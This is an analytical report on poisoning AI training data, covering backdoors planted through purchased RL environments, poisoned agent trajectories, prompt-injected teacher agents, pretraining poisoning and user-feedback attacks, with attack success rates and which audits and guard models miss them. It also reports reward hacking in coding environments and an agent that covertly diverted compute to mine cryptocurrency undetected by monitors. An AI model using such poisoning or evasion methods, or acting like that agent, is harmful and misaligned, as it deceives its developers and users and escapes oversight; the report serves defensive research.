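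Even so, the attack needs little poisoned data. Its success depended on the number of poisoned prompts and hardly changed with the amount of clean data, which fits the pattern Souly and colleagues found in fine-tuning. One purchased environment can support hundreds of tasks, so a single hostile environment could supply all 200 poisoned prompts. With eight attempts per prompt and five passes through the data, each poisoned prompt led to 40 scored attempts during training.

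Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to reach a similar success rate, but the resulting backdoor worked on a narrower range of tasks and was easier to notice. In one comparison on a small Qwen model, the reinforcement learning backdoor worked in 82% of tests on harmful agent tasks and code, which were unlike the training data, compared with 39% for a fine-tuned backdoor. Fine-tuning on 200 poisoned examples also lowered the model's ordinary safety score by 8.1 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.5.

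The attack's main weakness is that its prompts look suspicious. Each contains the same kind of long instructions and an openly harmful request, which would be out of place in a set of mathematics problems. If 200 of 8,200 prompts are poisoned, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned prompt. A filter for harmful requests should find many more. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the long triggers are easier to detect than the short ones used in fine-tuning attacks. They tested only defences applied to the finished model, so their results do not show whether a review of the training data would catch the prompts.

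It is also unclear whether the method works for anything subtler than making a model comply with harmful requests. None of these experiments tested a subtler task, such as one that favours a company's software, which would contain nothing for a safety filter to find. They also didn't use the kind of agent environments that vendors sell, and they included no further training after the backdoor was planted.

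### Clean tasks that strengthen an earlier backdoor

An attacker can avoid suspicious tasks by planting a weak backdoor earlier and letting ordinary reinforcement learning strengthen it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) first poisoned some of the fine-tuning data for Qwen3 8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to teach the models to send the user's question to a server that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of responses, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

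The team then trained both models with GRPO on clean tasks. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it often scored higher than the model's unaided attempts and got a higher advantage. Qwen3 8B never contacted the server in the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so in nearly every attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate reached about 98%. On questions unlike those in training, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude.

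When the poisoned examples included a trigger, the models contacted the server more selectively. On new questions with the trigger, Qwen's rate of contacting the server rose from about 1% to about 30%, and it never did so without the trigger. Claude reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without.

The server could also change the model's answers. In one test, the server added a recommendation for a 3D printer brand to the answers it returned. Qwen copied the recommendation into its own responses, and training reinforced the copied text along with the correct answer. After training, Qwen mentioned the brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even though it no longer needed to contact the server. Replacing the advertisement with insecure code raised the rate of insecure code in Qwen's answers from 6% to 72%. Claude refused to copy the advertisement, but it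 still sent out users' questions.

For the attack to work, the attacker must poison an earlier stage of training, and the training environment must allow connections to the internet. In the experiment, the server also had the correct answers because the tasks came from public datasets. An outsider would not have the answers to a private set of tasks, but the vendor that wrote the tasks would. A vendor that sells both example responses and environments might therefore be able to carry out both stages of the attack, though nobody has tested this. The earlier backdoor must also be strong enough. When Lai and colleagues repeated the training from a more weakly poisoned model, the behaviour did not grow.

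### Attacks on game-playing agents

Researchers have studied poisoned environments for longer in game-playing agents, which are small neural networks that learn to choose moves. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on developers who download a ready-made opponent for their agent to practise against. The malicious opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a short sequence of moves that serves as the trigger. If the agent responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. The agent's normal reward for winning then reinforces the planted response, so the attacker doesn't need access to the rewards or the training software.

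With the trigger rate set at 3%, the attack's success ranged from 31% to 91% across three Atari games, two training methods and two types of network. The highest figure came from the boxing game, with a network that had a memory of earlier moves. In Pong, success never exceeded 48%. In the third game, further training against honest opponents reduced the attack's success only from 83% to 70%.

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, put malicious code in the training software by replacing the component that stores an agent's recent experience. The replacement altered the agent's observations and rewards when a mark appeared on the screen. Across six Atari games, the agent took the attacker's chosen action in 23% to 100% of cases when the mark was present. Retraining the agent does not help if the developer keeps using the same component. A second attack succeeded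 at least 99% of the time, but it edits the parameters of a finished model, so it is not data poisoning.

We can learn little about language models from either set of success rates. The Atari agents choose from a few possible moves, so a fixed sequence of them is easy to learn. They also learn one game at a time, while a language model enters reinforcement learning with extensive pretraining and often some safety training. A coding task usually has no opponent that can lose on purpose, because the reward comes from tests.

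The closest equivalent to a malicious opponent might be a simulated customer in an environment that trains agents to deal with people. The customer could become easier to satisfy whenever the agent recommends a certain product. Barber and Denain report growing interest in environments with extended conversations like these, but the Atari results can't show whether the attack would work there.

The component attack requires the developer to run the attacker's code inside the training program, which is plausible for a small team using public libraries. But a large lab can run a vendor's environment separately from the software that updates the model, because the environment normally needs only to present a task and return a result.

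### Reward errors that nobody planted

Accidental errors are indirect evidence because they show what kinds of faults get past existing checks. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes faults that recur in vendors' environments. In one example, a simulated sales database returns old records, so the environment punishes an agent for sensible decisions and the agent learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a customer support agent earns its reward by marking a ticket as resolved, even if the customer still has the problem. An environment may also fail to clear the results of one attempt before the next, so the model gets credit or blame for something it did not do.

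These examples come from a practitioner, who gives no figures for how common each fault is, but other accounts also describe problems with quality. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, resulting in many useless environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments and had to deal with leaked reference answers and with solutions the model could recover from the environment itself.

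*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such errors reach training data. It used a public dataset of 5,016 agent runs, all with code that passed the tests, on which the dataset's creators had fine-tuned a coding model. Rajan ran the code from 873 of these runs alongside the correct fix. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different results in a situation the bug report described. Many differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of a list. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model then reviewed the same differences. Both models judged 6.4% to be wrong fixes, and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person checked these judgements.

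Some of the wrong fixes detected the exact input the test used. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens. An attacker might want a coding model to learn that kind of change, and here it entered the training data because the tests did not cover it.

The effects of such errors on the trained model are less certain. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in real coding environments led to broader misalignment, meaning the model also acted against its developer's intentions in other settings. Rajan also cites an experiment on short programming problems in which training with weak tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.2 points. Both findings can be right, because a score on programming problems would not necessarily reveal misalignment elsewhere.

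This evidence suggests that a saboteur could make a planted flaw look like an ordinary mistake, though it doesn't show that anyone has sabotaged a grader. For example, a vendor caught selling a task with a missing security test could plausibly blame carelessness.

### What the usual checks would catch

A solution audit is a search for wrong answers that a grader accepts. Rajan had a language model write faulty fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and ran those that passed the tests to see whether they behaved differently from the correct fix. The tests accepted at least one faulty fix on 22.4% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the fixes, and on an average of 57.8% when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. A clean result from a weak auditor is therefore only weak evidence that a stronger model would find nothing to exploit during training.

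Rajan spent about 30 cents per task on language model calls for an audit, whereas buying a task usually costs hundreds of dollars. Repairing a task takes more care, because 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix exposes this mistake.

An audit would probably catch a grader that accepts insecure code, as long as the correct fix is secure. But if the same vendor wrote the fix and the tests, both could contain the same planted flaw, so the audit could miss it. An audit would not catch the poisoned prompts Guo and colleagues used, because their checker worked correctly.

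Pass-rate filters remove tasks that a model always fails or always solves. Researchers told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3% and might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%. These limits catch impossible tasks and graders that give everything the same score. They offer little protection against deliberate poisoning, because the model learns most from tasks with mixed results. Guo and colleagues chose poisoned prompts on which other models had mixed success. Without this selection, the attack's average success fell from 65% to 48%. A pass-rate filter would tend to keep the most effective prompts, and might drop them only after the model had learned the planted behaviour.

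Reading trajectories shows what the model did to earn its reward. Auriel W recommends it for distinguishing the model's mistakes from the environment's faults, and considers an environment failure rate above 5% a sign that the developer should fix the environment before training further. In the attack by Guo and colleagues, 200 prompts produced 8,000 attempts, so a reader or a safety filter would have thousands of chances to detect harmful text.

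Less obvious behaviour is harder to find, especially with automated readers. Lai and colleagues ran a safety filter on 409 of Claude's training attempts, and it flagged 13, none of which involved the attacker's server. They also used a language model as a general auditor, but even after they repeatedly improved its instructions, only one of the 22 attempts it flagged was a real case. The team thinks a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably have caught the attack. Developers could make such reviews easier by listing every outside address a model contacts during training, since the list would be much shorter than the full trajectories.

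Isolation means running a vendor's code where it cannot reach the internet, other vendors' tasks or the software that updates the model. Without internet access, the models in Lai and colleagues' experiment could not have reached the attacker's server, so training would have had nothing to reinforce. Isolation would also stop an environment from tampering with the training software, as in the component attack on Atari agents. If a task needs the web, the developer can supply saved pages or allow only a few approved sites.

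Network controls can reveal problems that other monitoring misses. Lai and colleagues describe an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that, during reinforcement learning, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Alibaba's training monitors missed it, and the company learned of it from firewall alerts.

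Isolation can't protect against a misleading task or a false score, because both have to reach the model for training to work. A developer can limit that risk by writing some of the tests itself, or by having a second vendor write them without seeing the first vendor's grader. The first vendor would then no longer control both the task and the definition of success.

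## Experiments on recorded agent runs

In reinforcement learning, a model has to try a harmful action before a reward can make that action more common. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs can teach an agent a harmful action it has never tried, because the agent learns to copy the harmful steps in a run along with the useful ones. Exposure therefore depends on who records the runs and on what the recorded agent reads during them.

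### How developers collect runs

Some runs are recordings of people at work. *computer-use-data-psai* (anaisleila) describes a public dataset for which paid workers followed written instructions to carry out computer tasks. A tool saved their typing and mouse movements, a video of the screen and a copy of each web page's structure. RTÉ reports that Meta captures clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots from its US staff as they use hundreds of websites, and that staff cannot opt out. Meta announced the programme in April 2026 and said its models needed real examples of how people use computers. Accounts conflict on whether the recordings have been used to train any model, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026).

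*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cost of manual labelling by extracting demonstrations from public screen recordings. Anyone who posts a software tutorial could therefore contribute to an agent's training.

A teacher model can also make the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the main study of poisoned agent runs, used a published method in which hundreds of agents with different assigned personalities, all powered by the same Llama model, explore websites. After every four steps, up to a limit of 40 steps, another copy of the model writes a goal that would explain what the agent has done. A third copy scores whether the run makes sense as an attempt at that goal, and the developer keeps the runs with high scores. Nobody has to write the tasks or demonstrate the actions, but the people who write the websites supply much of what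 the teacher reads.

### Why one bad step is hard to spot

A reviewer can judge many chatbot answers from the question and answer alone, but needs more context to judge a step in an agent's run. For example, a customer service agent may need to send a customer's address to a delivery company but should not send it to an unknown server, and both steps can look like routine tool calls. A human reviewer may also be unable to see what caused a bad step, because web pages can contain hidden text that an agent reads but a browser does not display.

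Recorded agent runs also give reviewers more to read. Suppose 200 of 4,000 runs each contain one bad step, and every run has 20 steps. Only 200 of the 80,000 steps are bad, so checking 100 random steps gives about a 22% chance of seeing one. Reading 100 complete runs, also chosen at random, raises the chance above 99%, but the reviewer then has to read 2,000 steps and recognise a bad one.

Automatic filters often look for failed runs. The first filter in *SynWeaver* (2026), a method for generating web tasks and runs, checks that a run ends with an explicit completion step, appears successful and does not get stuck in a loop. A poisoned run can pass all three checks. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, the attacker edits a few turns of a run and leaves the rest unchanged, so the agent still finishes its original task.

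### A supplier who sells poisoned runs

Boisvert and colleagues tested their attacks on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to help simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, an agent uses working copies of websites to complete tasks such as looking up an order. The planted behaviour was to send the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server and then carry on with the task.

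In the simplest attack, a data supplier includes poisoned runs in a dataset that the developer buys or downloads. The team added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones from τ-Bench and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Forty poisoned examples had no effect, and 80 produced the behaviour in 1% of tests, but 100 produced it in 97%. On WebArena, where each of the 45,000 clean examples was a single page and the action taken on it, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned examples. With 454, or 1% of the data, it succeeded 99% of the time.

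These numbers are well below the 750 examples that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for a similar data-stealing backdoor. The two teams used different tasks and training settings, so the number for a commercial agent could be lower or higher than either. Because of the steep rise between 80 and 100 examples, an attacker who cannot test the result would want to supply many more than the minimum.

With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded in 47% of tests on a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The behaviour also transferred more readily to new settings in the larger models. After training on poisoned shop data, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of airline tests, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

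Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned agents did ordinary tasks as well as clean ones, which is roughly right. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 35.4% of shop tasks after training with 200 poisoned examples and 41.7% after clean training, but each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The original model completed only 22.6%, so a developer would still see a large improvement after training on the poisoned data.

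An attack that interrupts the task is much easier to notice. When the team instead trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website, the agent did so in 69% of tests but completed only 5% of its tasks.

### A base model with a backdoor

A developer who starts from someone else's model can inherit a backdoor even if every recorded run they train it on is clean. Boisvert and colleagues heavily poisoned models, then fine-tuned them on clean runs. The poisoned examples equaled 50% of the clean data on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena. The backdoor still worked in over 90% of τ-Bench tests after up to 5,000 clean examples, and in every WebArena test.

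This seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that enough clean fine-tuning can almost eliminate a backdoor. The training settings may explain part of the difference. In the main τ-Bench test, the team fine-tuned on clean data at one-tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor, so the clean data changed the model less. In a smaller test, they used the original rate but trained only a small set of added parameters, and the backdoor still worked every time.

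The team also tried Watch the Weights, a defence that checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of normal τ-Bench tasks and all normal WebArena tasks. Its baseline for normal activity came from other data, so the benchmark tasks registered as unusual. Developers who pretrain their own models avoid the risk of downloading a poisoned one, while those who build agents on downloaded models have to trust the supplier.

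### A web page or tool that misleads the teacher

In the third attack, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or a tool's output that the teacher reads while recording runs, without ever touching the dataset. If the teacher follows them, its harmful action becomes part of a demonstration, and the developer trains the student on it. The prompt injection thus becomes data poisoning and affects everyone who uses the student.

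Training on recorded agent runs changes who can poison post-training data. A contractor has to be hired and a supplier has to sell data to the developer, but a website's author only needs the teacher agent to visit the site. The attacker doesn't have to know which developer is collecting data, although the injected instructions must call for actions that the teacher can take.

For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues simulated a tool presented as a compliance logger that contained instructions to leak customer details. This produced 200 poisoned examples among 4,000. For WebArena, they hid instructions in pages that the teacher visited. After the goal-writing and scoring models had filtered the runs, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples were poisoned. When the same instructions appeared again in testing, the students leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tests and 92% of WebArena tests. Training also raised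 their success rate on ordinary tasks from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

Some of that leaking was ordinary prompt injection. Before training on the poisoned runs, the students already followed the instructions in 17% of τ-Bench tests and 41% of WebArena tests. The poisoned training added about 83 and 51 percentage points, respectively. It made the agents much more likely to follow one attacker's text, but the attack works only if that text appears again when the agent is in use. This could easily happen if the agent returns to the attacker's page or tool. The team did not test whether a misled teacher could pass on a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger, as a supplier can.

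### Screening runs and training further

The injected instructions remain in the recorded runs, so a filter has obvious text to look for. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guard models (language models that flag unsafe content) on runs from teacher models misled by these instructions. The table shows the results.

| Guard model | Poisoned web examples caught | Clean web examples flagged | Poisoned τ-Bench examples caught | Clean τ-Bench examples flagged |
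|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The team suspects that the injected instructions also misled some of the guard models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reacted mainly to addresses and card numbers, which are common in customer service data. None of the four guard models caught more than 8% of a dishonest supplier's examples, which contained no instructions to the agent.

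AprielGuard's result on web data is better than the team's discussion suggests. Removing 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples would leave about 380, which might weaken the attack considerably. The supplier's attack became reliable only somewhere between 225 and 454 examples, so 380 may not be enough. The team argues that it is, because the supplier's attack began to work at 225, but nobody retrained the student on the filtered data.

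The two guards tested on the finished agent did little to stop the attack. LlamaFirewall reduced its success rate on WebArena from 92% to 85%, and neither guard had any effect on τ-Bench.

Later reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench model with the supplier's backdoor and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, its success on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still worked in 99.6% of tests. The clean tasks did not contain the trigger, so there were no leaks for training to correct. Even with the trigger present, an agent that leaked data and then finished the task would have earned the full reward. The team suggests scoring individual steps as well as the outcome, but did not test this. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training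 could suppress a backdoor from fine-tuning, so suppression may depend on whether later training covers the planted behaviour.

### Planting the behaviour through pretraining alone

An attacker who can't reach the teacher might still influence an agent by putting text on the web that ends up in pretraining data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The team trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned it into a command-line agent through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script without touching the model.

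The team compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind, such as a technical note, stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. The other imitated a conversation in which an agent responds to the trigger with the command. The team also compared two triggers, a string of rare characters and any file path containing a certain company's name. The table gives results after all the post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. In the columns for 32 attempts, the attack counts as successful on a test prompt if the agent writes the command at least once.

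| Trigger and model size | Prose documents, 32 attempts | Prose documents, one attempt | Imitated conversations, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0%) |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) | 0.3% (0.0–0.9%) |
| File path, 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9%) |
| Rare characters, 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1%) |
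| Rare characters, 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0%) |
| Rare characters, 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1%) |

Web content alone can therefore produce a harmful agent action that survives clean post-training, but the rate depends heavily on how the poisoned content is designed. Prose documents worked much better than imitated conversations, perhaps because clean post-training replaces conversational habits more easily than beliefs about what a situation requires. File paths worked better as triggers than rare characters, and they are more worrying because a user's request can contain one without any help from the attacker.

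Individual runs varied widely around these averages. With the file-path trigger, the same recipe gave rates from 24% to 84% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Only the largest model had consistently high rates. In the prose design, the average rose with model size for both triggers, and the team expects much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. Results from three small model sizes are weak evidence for that prediction, but they give no reason to expect that scale will solve the problem.

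Testing the pretrained model could miss the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest model with the file-path trigger wrote the attacker's command at an average rate of 30% over 32 attempts, and the rate in one run was as low as 1.3%. The average rose to 92% after fine-tuning on clean examples that taught the model to act as an agent. On prompts without the trigger, the finished models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

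Reaching these rates took about 500,000 prose documents, while a few hundred poisoned examples were enough in recorded runs. With 250 documents, the file-path backdoor didn't appear at any model size. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured for web comments, an attacker would have to try to post on about 13 million pages with comments to get 500,000 documents into a dataset. An attacker could publish whole pages instead, but the team added its documents to an already filtered corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how many would survive filtering.

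An attacker needs only to publish content on the web to mislead a teacher model, and fine-tuning requires far fewer examples than pretraining. For an outsider, agent runs collected on live websites are therefore a more efficient target than pretraining, as long as the teacher visits pages containing the attacker's instructions and follows them.

### Teachers that refuse and websites that outsiders cannot edit

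The most important number here is how often the teacher obeys injected instructions, which Boisvert and colleagues do not report. Suppose a teacher records 54,000 steps and an attacker controls the page at 5% of them, or 2,700. If the teacher obeys half the time, 1,350 poisoned examples go to the filters. If it obeys 1% of the time, only 27 do, far below the 225 at which the web attack began to work.

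The experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024, as teachers. A developer with a more resistant teacher could be much safer than these results suggest, because a smaller share of attempts would succeed. But the attack depends mainly on how many attempts succeed, and that number also grows with the amount of data collected. If the developer collects ten times as many steps under the same conditions, the 27 examples become 270.

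Closed copies of websites offer stronger protection against outsiders. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), agents train entirely inside cloned sites, where a program checks whether they completed each task. The agents keep improving as training continues. Skills learned on artificial sites can carry over to real ones. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on generated websites completed 27.4% of tasks on a benchmark of real websites, compared with 5.6% for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. The trained agent completed only 7% to 15% of tasks on some harder sites, so developers may still want recordings from live sites.

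Training an agent on a closed copy of a website means trusting the company that builds the copy instead of the many people who write web pages. If that company copies reviews or forum posts from the original site, it could copy injected instructions too. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) warns that a generated site may look plausible even though its tasks do not work, and proposes checking and repairing each site before training. Those checks test whether the site works, so they might miss a working page that misleads the agent.

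### Limiting what a recorded agent can do

Both data-leaking attacks relied on an action that could send information to any address. On WebArena, the researchers had to add this action to the agent. As with purchased environments, a developer could block unknown addresses or discard every run in which the agent tries to contact one. Such a rule would catch the attacks in these experiments without relying on guard models, which were bad at detecting suspicious steps.

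The rule would not cover every harmful action. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could teach an agent to delete data, change permissions or email confidential material through an approved service. A stricter filter could compare each action with what the task requires. For example, a request to check an address would not justify changing someone's permissions. This filter would take more work to set up, and would be difficult to apply when a task leaves the agent a lot of choice. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends similar limits for finished agents, including isolation, minimal permissions and human approval of risky commands. These can prevent harm even when the developer has not found the poison.

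### Watching the people who record runs

A contractor could deliberately record a bad step, though contractors are not exposed to injected instructions in the same way as a teacher model. Data vendors already monitor many of their workers closely. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) describes real-time tracking of keystrokes, errors and productivity in supply chains where layers of subcontractors make it hard to see who does the work.

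The most detailed allegations concern Outlier, a Scale AI platform with more than 900,000 freelance workers. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about it in four European countries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers and recordings of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found they could turn one of these files into a video of the whole work session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says workers consent to its practices, and that no regulator has ruled on the complaints.

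This kind of monitoring could help a vendor trace a poisoned run to the account that produced it. It might also reveal a worker who pastes in a chatbot's output. It is less likely to expose a saboteur while they work, because someone who adds one harmful step types and clicks much like everyone else.

The account may not belong to the person using it either. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. The owner passes the identity check, then sells or rents the account to someone in another country. The new user hides their location by routing their connection through a home address. One dealer told the reporters he prepared ten accounts a day, and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. Dealers have reasons to exaggerate, and one took $100 from the reporters without handing over an account. Outlier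 told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every worker's identity and uses behavioural signals to detect fraud.

The people in these reports wanted better pay, not to corrupt a model. But a saboteur could use the same market to get around a limit on how much data each person may contribute, and investigators would find someone else's name on the work. Repeated face checks would make this harder unless the account's real owner cooperates. Workers often aren't told whose model they are training, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*. This secrecy may deter some targeted attacks, but it also means that a worker who notices something wrong may not know which developer to warn.

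### What small models and benchmark sites leave untested

The WebArena agents completed only about one task in six. At that success rate, a drop in performance that would be obvious in a capable agent could go unnoticed, so the claim that poisoning does not harm ordinary work needs testing on stronger models. The largest model either team trained on poisoned data had 32 billion parameters, and Boisvert and colleagues used it only for the supplier's attack on τ-Bench.

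Both the attack and the defence are also simpler on benchmark sites than in practice. The researchers could place instructions wherever the teacher would see them and show the same instructions to the student later. On the live web, an attacker has to guess which pages a teacher will visit, and a page may change or disappear before the trained student visits it.

Both studies mostly tested fixed, conspicuous actions, such as sending data to one server or running one command. Neither tested a subtler habit, such as choosing the attacker's company when it charges slightly more than its rivals, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a reasonable decision.

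## Experiments and deployed systems that learn from users

To mislead a teacher agent, an attacker has to publish something that the agent will read. An attacker can influence a product that learns from its users more directly, by using it. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-up, keeps a suggested edit or types an annoyed follow-up message, the developer converts that reaction into a training reward. The developer then releases the updated model to the same users, whose reactions supply the next round of rewards.

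InstructGPT's customers could contribute prompts in 2022, but only contractors ranked the responses. When a system learns from user feedback, the same user supplies both the prompt and the judgement. Anthropic's crowdworkers also did both, but they had to be hired. Ordinary users still cannot write the model's response, which limits what they can teach it.

### How accepting a suggestion becomes a reward

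Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple example from Cursor, a coding tool. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion. Suppose the developer wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion could earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

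expected reward of showing the suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

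The same arithmetic shows how dishonest users could change what the model learns. Suppose honest users accept a certain insecure suggestion 20% of the time, so training discourages it. If an attacker's accounts always accept it, overall acceptance reaches 25% once those accounts make up one in sixteen of the times it is shown. For a suggestion that appears 1.6 million times between updates, the attacker would need 100,000 acceptances. For one that involves a rarely used code library and appears 160 times, ten would be enough. A large user base therefore protects common topics much better than obscure ones. A real model doesn't learn about each suggestion separately, though, so honest reactions to similar code would offset some of the attacker's effort.

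### What an account holder can plant

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, July 2025, later revised) reports the main experiment on this kind of attacker. The attacker chooses prompts and ratings but can't write or edit a response, so they give the model a true statement and a false one, ask it to pick one at random, and rate the answer highly when it picks the false one. As with purchased tasks, the reward has little effect unless the model gives the wanted answer sometimes but not always.

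Models do follow such prompts. Among small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the attacker's answer 47% of the time and Zephyr 7B 68%. GPT-5, a stronger model, did so 43% of the time, so its greater capability offered little protection at this step. The team did not train GPT-5 on the results.

Hillel and colleagues mostly trained Zephyr and checked their results on Qwen. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The main training method, KTO, learns from single responses marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need two responses to the same prompt.

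The team first measured how much this kind of training could change a model's beliefs if the attacker could write directly into the dataset. When the attacker had that access, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers. These figures are an upper bound for the method and don't describe what a user can do.

The next table gives the results for an attacker with only a user's access. Each multiple-choice question had two options, so random guessing would pick the false one half the time.

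| Planted content | False or insecure option chosen, before and after | Open answers after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animals, random choice only | 5% → 51% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Fictional animals, with the target question added to the prompt | 5% → 65% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
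| Insecure code | 53% after the attack | 60% of solutions were insecure |

In the first row, the attack mostly made the model unsure. The model went from rejecting the false statement to choosing it about half the time. The results for financial news are stronger, but the model was wrong about a third of the time before the attack.

Open answers matter more in practice, because users rarely offer a chatbot two options. In the open-answer tests, the attack almost always failed to plant false facts. Even when Hillel and colleagues poisoned 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the training settings. The team used a learning rate one-fifth as high for the open-answer tests to stop the model from collapsing. Souly and colleagues found that a lower rate can greatly increase the number of poisoned examples an attack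 needs.

Insecure code was the exception. The planted flaw switched off a security check on web connections, and it appeared in 60% of open coding answers after only 200 poisoned examples. The team's explanation is that the model could already write code with or without the check, so training only had to make the insecure version more likely. For a fictional animal, training had to overcome the model's tendency to say that the animal did not exist. The example requests in training and testing concern the same trading site, so the flaw might not spread to other kinds of code. Even so, this is the study's most worrying result, because coding tools already train on live feedback.

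The attack was much weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. The team reports an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. It calls this comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with the 51% and 65% listed for KTO in the table. A service that trains on side-by-side choices may therefore be less exposed than one that trains on single ratings, but one set of DPO runs isn't enough to establish this.

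Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack, since scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, even in the run where the attacker wrote directly into the data. However, the team built the feedback logs itself and trained each model on them once. It did not attack a live service or test whether the service's filters would detect the prompts.

### Is a tenth of the feedback realistic?

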